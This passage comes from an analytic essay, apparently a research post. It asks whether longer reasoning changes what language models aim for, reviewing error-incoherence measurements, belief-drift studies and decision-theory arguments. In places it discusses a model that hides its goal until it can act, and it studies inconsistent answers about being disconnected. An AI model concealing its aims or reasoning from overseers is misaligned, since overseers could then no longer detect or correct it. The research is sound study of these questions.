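Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Hägele and colleagues checked that estimates averaged over all the questions stabilize at about 30 attempts, though estimates for a single question may not. In the main GPQA and MMLU results, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one, so their responses could show uncertainty.

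### Longer attempts and larger budgets

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. In SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Bias could not be computed for safety questions without answer options, but the answers varied more in meaning when the reasoning was longer. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

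Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each question's attempts at the median length and compared error-incoherence between the shorter and longer halves. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. The same was true of long and short series of actions in SWE-bench.

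Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The drop in incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

Averaging helped more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging E attempts divided the variance by E and did not change the bias, as theory predicts for independent attempts. For the fourth model in the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.67 to 0.17 and error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.33. Averaging 32 attempts would cut error-incoherence to about 0.06. However, an agent cannot average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

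The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and the same or higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. RobertM objected to the abstract's emphasis on the increases, and pointed out that in Google's Gemma 3 family error-incoherence fell with size for four of the five groups of questions. The paper's revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right.

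### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

To study size under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate an optimizer. The loss was a quadratic function of four variables,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

which is shaped like a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at b. A hand-written program walked downhill in small steps of equal length, and the transformers learned to predict each step as a string of digits. They had between 47,000 and 5 million weights. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with its own predictions determining where it went next.

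As the transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

That conclusion fits poorly with the view that trained networks have no objective. On average, the larger transformers ended close to the right place, as a network with the right target and imperfect control would. The scatter did not come from chance, because the transformers always chose the most probable token, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance measures how the results differed between starting points. RobertM adds that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. They had learned from the same optimizer as the large ones, and nothing suggests that they had a different target.

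### Why long attempts and large budgets point in different directions

Error-incoherence rises when a model happens to reason for longer, but tends to fall when its reasoning budget grows. These two results would conflict only if both measured the effect of extra thinking.

Suppose six of ten attempts at a question go smoothly and reach the same answer after 2,000 tokens. The other four run into a contradiction, continue for 8,000 tokens and end with different answers. The long attempts are less consistent, but their length didn't cause the disagreement. If the researcher then raises the reasoning budget, the smooth attempts might use the extra tokens to check their work, while two of the other four find their mistake and reach the majority answer. All ten attempts are now longer, and they agree more often. Natural reasoning length depends partly on how an attempt goes, whereas the researcher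 sets the budget before the attempt begins, so changing the budget gives better evidence of what additional thinking does.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured how misleading it can be to compare accuracy by reasoning length. They interrupted models at intervals during mathematics problems and had them answer immediately on a separate copy of the reasoning while the original continued. Accuracy among the attempts still running fell as the reasoning grew longer, but attempts that finish early are more likely to be correct, so a growing share of those that remain are wrong. If three of four attempts hold the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the rest drops from 75% to 50% without any answer changing.

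Zhou and colleagues separated the two causes exactly by following the same attempts from one checkpoint to the next. The table shows the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy of attempts still running | Due to changed answers | Due to attempts finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
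| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |

In every row, the attempts that continued got better, while the curve a casual observer would plot went down. These are small models and the measure is accuracy, so the result does not carry over directly to error-incoherence. But it shows that a decline with length can appear even when thinking is helping.

Hägele and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing attempts at the same question, but their comparison has another weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the options than a short one can. Long attempts would then produce more varied wrong answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

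Other studies found worse results with longer thinking. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared 312 attempts in which a 32-billion-weight model naturally wrote more than 8,000 tokens with attempts that the researchers had forced to be long. Accuracy fell at almost the same rate in both, from about 54% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to about 48% at 12,000 to 16,000. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ghosal and colleagues that inserting the word "Wait" to prolong reasoning made answers more variable. Making a model continue after it would have stopped is itself an intervention, and apparently a worse one for consistency than giving it a larger budget. The effect of longer thinking on consistency therefore depends on how researchers obtain the extra text.

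Larger budgets may help because they leave room for correction. Hägele and colleagues consider this likely, but when they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, they found no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence from a test in which they interrupted the 1.5-billion-weight model at 90 points where it held a correct answer, inserting a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer at once, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. At least on problems it can already solve, even this small model corrects disturbances as it reasons rather than simply accumulating them.

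### From inconsistent errors to a missing goal

An agent with a single objective can still choose inconsistently, so inconsistency is not good evidence against a single objective. For example, suppose the ideal agent chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 if it succeeds. If the risky action's true success rate is 0.6, it is the right choice. An agent that runs one simulation picks it only if that simulation succeeds, which happens in 60% of attempts. With three simulations the agent chooses correctly about 65% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. Its utilities are the same in every attempt, but its choices differ because its estimates of the success rate differ.

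The measure itself behaves oddly in this case. Score the agent as SWE-bench scores a single unit test, with 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. If it is right with probability p, then

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), error = 1 − p

and error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which is just p. It therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.98 as the ideal agent thinks longer. An agent with one unchanging goal, getting steadily better at pursuing it, would look more and more like a hot mess. This cannot be the whole explanation of the comparison between short and long attempts, where accuracy was about equal. But it does mean that high error-incoherence is what one should expect from a competent agent whose rare mistakes are accidents.

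Error-incoherence also measures distance from the correct answer, which may differ from the model's own aim, if it has one. A model whose only goal was to please its questioner might guess at different preferences from each set of worked examples, so its answers would scatter despite that single goal. Conversely, RobertM notes that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and the authors agree. Another commenter points out that randomizing is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies moves on purpose, and a score based on one correct move per round would record this as variance.

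A model might also keep its goal but lose track of it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes agents that read an important instruction early on and, thousands of tokens later, act as if they had never read it. The post predicts that this accounts for most of the inconsistency in long attempts. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, which should correct the behaviour if the values are intact. The post reports no results, but the experiment looks easy to run and would show whether an agent had forgotten its goal or never had one.

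One of the authors conceded in the discussion below RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and the authors revised their blog post. The narrower name matters here because the study does not measure whether the errors within one attempt fit together. An agent that drew a goal at random for each attempt and pursued it skilfully would get the same score as one that wandered aimlessly to the same results.

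The authors still defend the paper's main inference, that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM had asked why anyone should feel reassured by a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. One author answered that any goal such a model pursued without being trained to would vary across copies of the model and over time. A commenter argued that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. The commenter added that a system that drew a new goal every day would keep undoing its own work.

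This argument is sensible, and it makes inconsistent failures some evidence against a stable wrong goal. But it applies only to the situations tested. A model that hid its goal until it had a chance to act on it might make only accidental errors before then, and RobertM thinks the study doesn't change how likely that is. The paper also makes an exception for training that consistently rewards the wrong thing, in which case it predicts that bias will dominate as models become more capable.

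### Measurements on newer models

Later studies confirm that models newer than those of 2025 are still inconsistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task half the time scores 0, though both have the same accuracy. Unlike error-incoherence, this measure gives reliable success and reliable failure the same score.

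Models also differ greatly from one another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when agents repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions, results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model, a GPT model, and on 46% for the least steady, a Claude Sonnet model. When the Sonnet model ran a larger set of 87 tasks, results on the median task hardly varied, and most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. If agents generally lacked goals, the variation would presumably be spread more evenly across models and tasks.

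*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) comes closer to measuring goals, because its dilemmas have no correct answer. In the first, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak and must either intervene against instructions or wait for a manager. In the second, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a support agent decides how much to tell a customer about a company's use of data. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma at each of five levels of seriousness, varying only the wording, and ran each version 100 times on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

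For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. The largest change was 99 points, for Sonnet 4.6. Some models were also steady in one dilemma and erratic in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the customer's data. Yet the same models often responded sensibly to the stakes. Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at first, but only 2% of the time as the price rose. In 22 of 27 combinations of model and dilemma, the choices stayed steady or moved almost entirely in one direction as the situation grew more serious.

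Libert and colleagues see two explanations that fit these results. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or there may be no such policy and the wording may help determine the choice. Their experiment did not vary how long the models reasoned, but the two explanations have different implications for longer thinking. More reasoning might help a model with an underlying policy apply it despite the wording. Without such a policy, the reasoning is just more text, and could change the choice as a paraphrase does.

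## Where the assumptions can fail

Rewording a prompt can change a model's choice even when the stakes are the same, and a long train of thought might do so too. This can happen even to an agent with a single fixed utility function. The proof that thinking cannot hurt if it uses no resources also requires that the agent can trust its later estimates, that its options don't change, and that it knew all the possible outcomes from the start. Some failures of these assumptions only make the agent choose badly, but others leave it with no settled utility for what it has discovered.

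### Estimates that drift in one direction

Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed utility of 0.55 and a gamble with an expected utility of 0.5. At first it estimates the gamble correctly and chooses the guaranteed option. Then it thinks for longer, keeps coming up with new ways to win, and raises its estimate of the gamble to 0.6. It now takes the gamble and gets 0.05 less on average than the guaranteed option, even though it values each outcome the same as before.

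This agent violates the reflection condition, because its current estimate is 0.5 but anyone who knew its habits would predict a later estimate of 0.6. A careful reasoner that knew about this drift would subtract 0.1 from its later estimate, and the extra thinking would do no harm. A reasoner that knew about the drift but couldn't correct for it should accept a loss of up to 0.05 to avoid thinking.

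Learned estimates can drift upwards even when their errors are unbiased. For example, a network might score plans that are all really worth 0.5, with each score equally likely to be 0.1 too high or too low. The agent takes the highest-scoring plan if its score exceeds the 0.55 it could get for certain.

| Plans considered | Chance that the best score is 0.6 | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.525 |
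| 2 | 3/4 | 0.5125 |
| 10 | 1023/1024 | 0.50005 |

The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is that at least one scores too high by chance. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. A careful reasoner avoids it by combining each score with what it knows about plans in general. Here it would conclude that a plan with a score of 0.6 is still worth 0.5. But it can do this only if it knows how noisy its scores are. A network that always compared two plans in training might instead learn to subtract 0.05 from the winning score, because that is the average excess with two plans. With ten plans the average excess is about 0.1, so the network would correct for only about half of it.

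He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable drift in six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models reasoned step by step about three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions that people had posted on the forum r/ChangeMyView for others to rebut, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step expressed a belief. The researchers then fitted the equation

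change in belief = M · (belief before the change) + constant + error

If the models satisfied the reflection condition, M would be about 0. A positive M means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. All three exceptions were paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to stick to its first view. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for one step of reasoning, and the drift can build up over several. At the rate for forecasts, the gap between beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 would grow from 0.6 to 0.72 after five steps. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely reduced the drift. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, M was not significantly different from 0 in any of the 18 set-ups, although those measurements were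 much less precise.

The drift was also associated with less accurate forecasts. Where M was 0, the models' forecasts were slightly more accurate than always answering 50%, and where M was 0.04, they were less accurate than that. For paper reviews, He and colleagues found no such link.

The study measures only the beliefs that a model expresses in text, so a model might write cautiously at first and boldly at the end while its underlying probability stayed the same. Random errors by the scoring model are a less likely explanation for the drift, because they would lower M. If the first score is too high by accident, the next one will usually be lower, which looks like a move against the original leaning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers had not systematically studied models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, so newer models may drift less or differently. The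 drift was largest for opinions, where it is hardest to tell whether an estimate or a utility moved.

### Why matching averages are not enough

An agent could have an M of exactly 0 and still be worse off for thinking. Skyrms describes a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If the bettor on π had such a worm and a free calculation showed that the digit was odd, the bettor would come to believe that it was even, name an even digit and win nothing.

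Each digit's estimate still averages 1, as it did without the worm, but the bettor would now do better to guess at once. The proof therefore requires more than matching averages. The agent must also accept each later estimate as the right one, as Skyrms's version of the condition for probabilities requires, and then act on what it concludes. Skyrms's other example, a compulsive loser, draws the right conclusion but then picks the worst option.

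### Coherent beliefs about unproved mathematics

Under the usual laws of probability, an agent has nothing to learn about mathematics. Hacking offered a way around this in his 1967 reply to Savage. An agent may treat a world as possible until it has ruled that world out through its own experience or reasoning, even if the world contains a hidden contradiction. Hacking called such worlds *personally possible*.

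Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, extends this idea to how an agent changes its mind. A student who has just learned to draw up truth tables may reasonably doubt the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, although it is true whatever p and q stand for. The student can become more confident with each row that comes out true, and the last row rules out every world in which the formula is false.

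In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone has opinions about A, about B and about "A or B", and is about to find out by a truth table whether A and B are both true. The person's plan for either result looks like this:

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| If both are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If they are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

The first row is an average of the other two, with weights of 1/6 and 5/6. For A, this gives 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4. The plan therefore satisfies the reflection condition. Pettigrew proves that an agent avoids bets that lose money in every world it still considers possible exactly when its plan has this kind of structure. The result also covers a flash of insight that the agent could not have described beforehand, because such an insight can rule out worlds directly.

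Pettigrew also applies Good's theorem to reasoning that takes time or effort, which explains why the same ignorance can be reasonable in one person and not in another. For example, a student who finds a law of logic slow to derive may have an excuse for doubting it, but a logic teacher who has derived it a hundred times does not.

The theory assumes that reasoning never rules out the actual world. An agent that makes an arithmetic mistake does rule it out, and the guarantee then doesn't cover how well the agent will do. Pettigrew's rules also put few constraints on the starting probabilities.

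In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and revises these probabilities day by day. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. They require that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If shares in one kind of statement kept starting at 50 cents and rising to 60 after further thought, a trader could buy at 50 and sell at 60 again and again, so the algorithm has to eliminate any such pattern in the long run.

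The algorithm learns to price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for large n, as long as those digits are hard to predict. It also comes to satisfy a form of the reflection condition:

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_f(n)(X_n))

Here E_n is the algorithm's estimate on day n, X_n is an uncertain mathematical quantity, f(n) is some later day, and ≈ means that the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. So for large n, the algorithm's current estimate of X_n nearly equals its current prediction of its later estimate.

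"Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, proves that an algorithm can meet the condition eventually. But the paper gives only poor bounds on how long that takes, so an agent that has to choose now can't rely on the result. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, such as what to think about next.

Some statements break the stricter form of the condition even for a flawless reasoner. Take the sentence "Tomorrow at ten, you will give this sentence a probability below one half." If the reasoner ends up giving it exactly one half, the sentence is false, so the right probability today, on that supposition, is 0. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm handles such cases correctly, and the probability it gives these sentences gets ever closer to one half. In other cases, it defers to its later probabilities.

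A trained agent's trust in its later estimates would have to be justified at every length of reasoning, including lengths it never reached in training. Training that scores only final answers does not enforce this.

### When others respond to the thinking

Thinking can also change the situation the agent is thinking about. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. Thinking can have a less direct effect, since other people may notice that an agent has been thinking and treat it differently.

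Suppose an agent owns a ticket that pays €100 if a remote digit of π is odd, and nothing if it is even. A dealer who cannot compute the digit could get €120 for the ticket if the digit is odd. Before anyone calculates the digit, the ticket is worth €50 to the owner and €60 to the dealer. The dealer offers €55, so both would gain from the sale.

Now suppose the owner works out the digit at no cost, and the dealer knows this but doesn't know the digit. The owner would then accept €55 only if the ticket were worthless, so the dealer withdraws the offer. No other price would work. Below €100, the dealer would still get the ticket only when it was worthless, and €100 or more exceeds the €60 the ticket is worth to the dealer on average.

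| What the owner does | What happens | Owner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| does not calculate | sells for €55 | €55 |
| calculates while the dealer watches | keeps the ticket | €50 |
| calculates in secret | sells if the digit is even, keeps the ticket if it is odd | €77.50 |

Free thinking gains the owner €22.50 if it is done in secret but loses €5 if the dealer knows about it, even for a perfect reasoner. When thinking can't be hidden, the owner does best to remain visibly ignorant. The owner's utilities are the same in all three rows, but the dealer offers €55 only if they believe the owner has not done the calculation. A defender of the theory can count selling before and after thinking as different actions, as Horvitz and colleagues did with early and late treatment. The utilities then stay fixed, but the proof that free thinking cannot hurt no longer applies.

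A trained agent is in the owner's position whenever the other side can read its reasoning or time its replies. To do well, it would have to predict what others will infer from its thinking and be able to think less when that would help. If a user has set a high reasoning budget, it may not be able to think less.

An agent may refuse free information even when nobody reacts to it. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A psychological test has already predicted the choice. The experimenter put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the test predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. *Evidential decision theory* rates each action by the outcome a person should expect after learning that they have taken it. If the test is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000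 for taking only the opaque box and $101,000 for taking both, so a follower of this theory takes only the opaque box.

Now suppose the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, and the test is just as accurate for people who look. Once the contents are known, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the contents are. The evidential reasoner therefore expects to take both boxes after looking, values looking at $101,000, and declines the offer. Savage's theory treats the contents as a fact that the choice cannot influence, so a reasoner who follows it takes both boxes with or without looking, and looking does it no harm. The two reasoners can want money equally and differ only in how they rate actions.

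An agent without precise probabilities may also want to avoid free information. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed such cases in 2008. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin out of sight, and an agent can take either €4 or a bet that pays €10 on heads, which is worth €5. A friend offers to reveal whether the coin "matches" some unrelated claim, meaning that the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. The agent knows nothing about the claim and allows it any probability from 0 to 1.

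If the friend says that they match, heads is as probable as the claim, and if the friend says that they don't, heads is as probable as the claim's being false. Either probability could be anything, so an agent that prepares for the worst will take the €4 whichever answer it hears. Before hearing the answer, the agent can work out that hearing it will lower the value of its choice from €5 to €4, so it would pay up to €1 not to hear it. Philosophers call this widening of the range of probabilities *dilation*.

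It is disputed whether a careful reasoner should ever hold a set of probabilities in this way, but limited reasoners come close to doing so. Pettigrew notes that an agent's opinions may be compatible with many ways of distributing probability over its possible worlds, and suggests that such an agent is obliged to think further only if all of those distributions favour doing so.

### Outcomes missing from the list

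A driver choosing between two highways may remember a third. If the third leads only to outcomes the driver had already considered, such as arriving on time or late, the driver's utilities already determine how to rate it. A new outcome is harder to deal with. For example, the driver may have thought that one highway would mean arriving on time with probability 0.6 and late with probability 0.4, and then realize that snow might leave the car stuck there overnight.

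The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013. To make room for the new possibility, the agent reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If the driver gives the snow a probability of 0.2, the probability of arriving on time falls to 0.48 and that of arriving late to 0.32, still a ratio of 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø call this *reverse Bayesianism*, because in ordinary Bayesian learning an agent rules possibilities out and shares their probability among the rest in proportion. Their rule does not determine what probability the driver should give the snow.

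It also does not determine how bad a night in the car would be. In their theory the old outcomes keep their utilities, say 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. If being stuck has a utility of −1, the highway has an expected utility of 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28. If it is −10, the expected utility is −1.52. Two drivers with identical utilities until that moment could therefore disagree about whether to take a slower, safer road with an expected utility of 0.2, and their earlier preferences would not show which of them was being faithful to the original goal.

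Goal invariance holds here in a narrow sense, because no existing utility has changed. But the choice now depends on a utility that the driver settled on only while thinking. More care would not have prevented this, since nobody can list every outcome in advance. A general rule helps more than a list because it can cover outcomes nobody has considered. For example, a bettor who cares only about euros has a utility for winning €15 before anyone mentions the possibility. A trained agent would need a similar rule that covers outcomes it never met in training. The rule would also have to be the right one, whereas the Sokoban network's rule agreed with its training reward only as long as its plans started from nothing.

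### Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

Sometimes a discovery removes the old outcomes from an agent's model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function refers to things that its new model may not contain, and it cannot rank its options until it has translated that function into the new model's terms.

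A designer could avoid the problem by defining the utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and the agent might learn to manipulate those inputs.

His alternative is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and to give the new state the average of the old utilities under that distribution. If the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the agent should expect the same sensations under both models. De Blanc combines any mismatches into a single number and has a program gradually adjust the translation to reduce that number.

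The method was tried on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. The best translation from ten runs of the program was as follows:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
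| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as hoped. But this case is easy because the agent can see when it is at an end. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.496. Yet the third old cell was both "next to the right end" and "two steps from the left end". In the new corridor, the first description fits the fourth cell and the second fits the middle one. The agent's utility function did not distinguish between the descriptions, because both applied to the same cell in the old corridor, so even perfect reasoning could not recover which one the agent wanted.

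De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. He also suggests that a programmer could write a utility function for one model and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. Later discoveries would then leave the goal unchanged, as long as the programmer had anticipated the right model. A trained agent has no written utility function to translate. Its goal would survive such a discovery only if training had shaped how the agent reinterprets its goals, as well as the goals themselves.

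### A goal that depends on an unfinished calculation

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to paint a door red. By its own standard, a red door has a utility of 10 if the millionth digit of π is 7 and −10 otherwise, and leaving the door alone has a utility of 0. Before computing the digit, the agent estimates the utility of painting as 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so it leaves the door alone and might well stop anyone else from painting it. If it then computes the digit and finds a 7, the estimate rises to 10, and the agent wants the door painted.

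On one view, the agent's goal has not changed. The utility of painting was a definite number from the start, like the winning digit in Savage's bet, and the agent didn't know it. The agent also has good reason to do the calculation. Choosing now is worth 0 to it, and choosing afterwards is worth 1 on average, because it has a one in ten chance of gaining 10. An agent that expected its goal to change would normally see thinking as a threat, like the bettor who would come to want to lose.

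Someone who has to live with the agent might disagree. After watching it refuse red paint for a year, they would reasonably have concluded that it wanted the door left as it was, and planned around that. Now it pursues the opposite result in the physical world. If a definition of the agent's goal can count this reversal as no change, it can do the same for any reversal. For example, an agent's utility could be defined as whatever it will prefer after an hour's thought. Its preferences could change in any way during that hour while its goal "as defined" stayed the same, so goal invariance would hold but would not help us predict what the agent will do.

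The two agents differ in whether the answer depends on how they think. Every correct method of computing π yields the same digit, so the first agent discovers something that was already settled. The second agent's preference may depend on which considerations occur to it first, so its thinking helps create the standard it applies. It therefore seems right to say that the first agent kept its goal, but misleading to say the same of the second. However, an observer can't predict what even the first agent will do without knowing both the definition of its goal and how far its calculation has got.

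Some proposals for AI use definitions of this kind. In 2012 Paul Christiano suggested defining a utility function as the verdict of a simulated person with a vast amount of time to think. The definition would fix the whole process in advance, so there would be one right answer, as with π. But nobody could carry out the calculation, so an AI with this goal would always have to act on its estimates of the verdict. If those estimates drifted in a predictable direction, as the beliefs in He and colleagues' study did, its behaviour would drift as if its goal had changed.

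A language model that reverses its moral view of an action after long reasoning could resemble either agent. It would resemble the first only if its training had made the question definite and the answer did not depend on the order of its thoughts.

| Assumption | How it can fail | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can trust its later estimates | Thinking inflates one option, or lucky scores win | The estimate |
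| Thinking leaves the options as they were | The dealer withdraws the offer | Neither has to; the options change |
| The agent has precise probabilities | Free information widens their range | The estimate |
| The agent knows every possible outcome | The driver thinks of being stuck in snow | The utility, which gains a new entry |
| The agent keeps its model of the world | The corridor turns out to have five cells | The utility, which needs translating |
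| The utility does not depend on an unfinished calculation | The digit of π turns out to be a 7 | The estimate, by the agent's definition; the utility, if one judges by the colour of the door |

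## Telling a change of goal from a change in competence

Suppose an agent chooses A when it has a minute to think and B when it has an hour. It may have wanted the same thing all along and needed the hour to discover that B was the better way to get it. Or thinking for an hour may have changed what it wanted. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which explanation is right.

### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

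Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about an agent's goal without knowing how rational the agent is. They model the agent as a reward R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and limitations. Together these produce a policy, p(R), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The observer knows the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward from it.

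"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any policy is compatible with any reward. For every policy there is a planner (a function from rewards to policies) that produces it whatever the reward, so an observer can pair that planner with any reward and still explain the policy. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

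If thinking time counts as part of the situation, the result applies to the agent that switches from A to B. At least five accounts fit its choices:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| B | finds the better option only after a long search |
| A after a minute, B after an hour | perfectly at every moment |
| A | well at first, but gets confused if it thinks for long |
| nothing in particular | follows a fixed habit of doing A early and B late |
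| B after a minute, A after an hour | always picks what it wants least |

In the first account the agent's goal stays the same, and in the second it changes, but both always predict the same choices. An observer therefore can't test goal invariance without restricting which planners are allowed.

Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. A realistic account of a person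 would be longer, because it would have to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. Preferring simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, so the result requires a language in which steps like "reverse the reward" are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. But counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

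An observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner that observation can't supply, and even a strong assumption leaves much unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a standard planner and counts the unknowns in the agent's rewards, its beliefs and the weight it gives to the future. By its formula, a world with ten states and two actions has 211 unknown numbers, of which behaviour reveals ten. The paper also reports a 2021 proof that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. Without the assumption about the planner, even many more environments would not be enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes only that a model of the world guides the agent, and derives limits on how well anyone could then predict its behaviour in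 a new environment.

Looking inside the agent can help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his manner, that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites here, yet both fit the call. Her decision procedure can show which one she has. She wants the money if it computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, and she wants to lose if it computes the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

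This works only if the quantities inside the procedure represent what they appear to represent. Bush and colleagues checked this for the Sokoban network's plans by altering a plan and watching the moves change. An observer would also need to know how the network represents how good a plan is to identify its goal, and nobody has found a similar quantity for that.

### Why a shift in choices proves little

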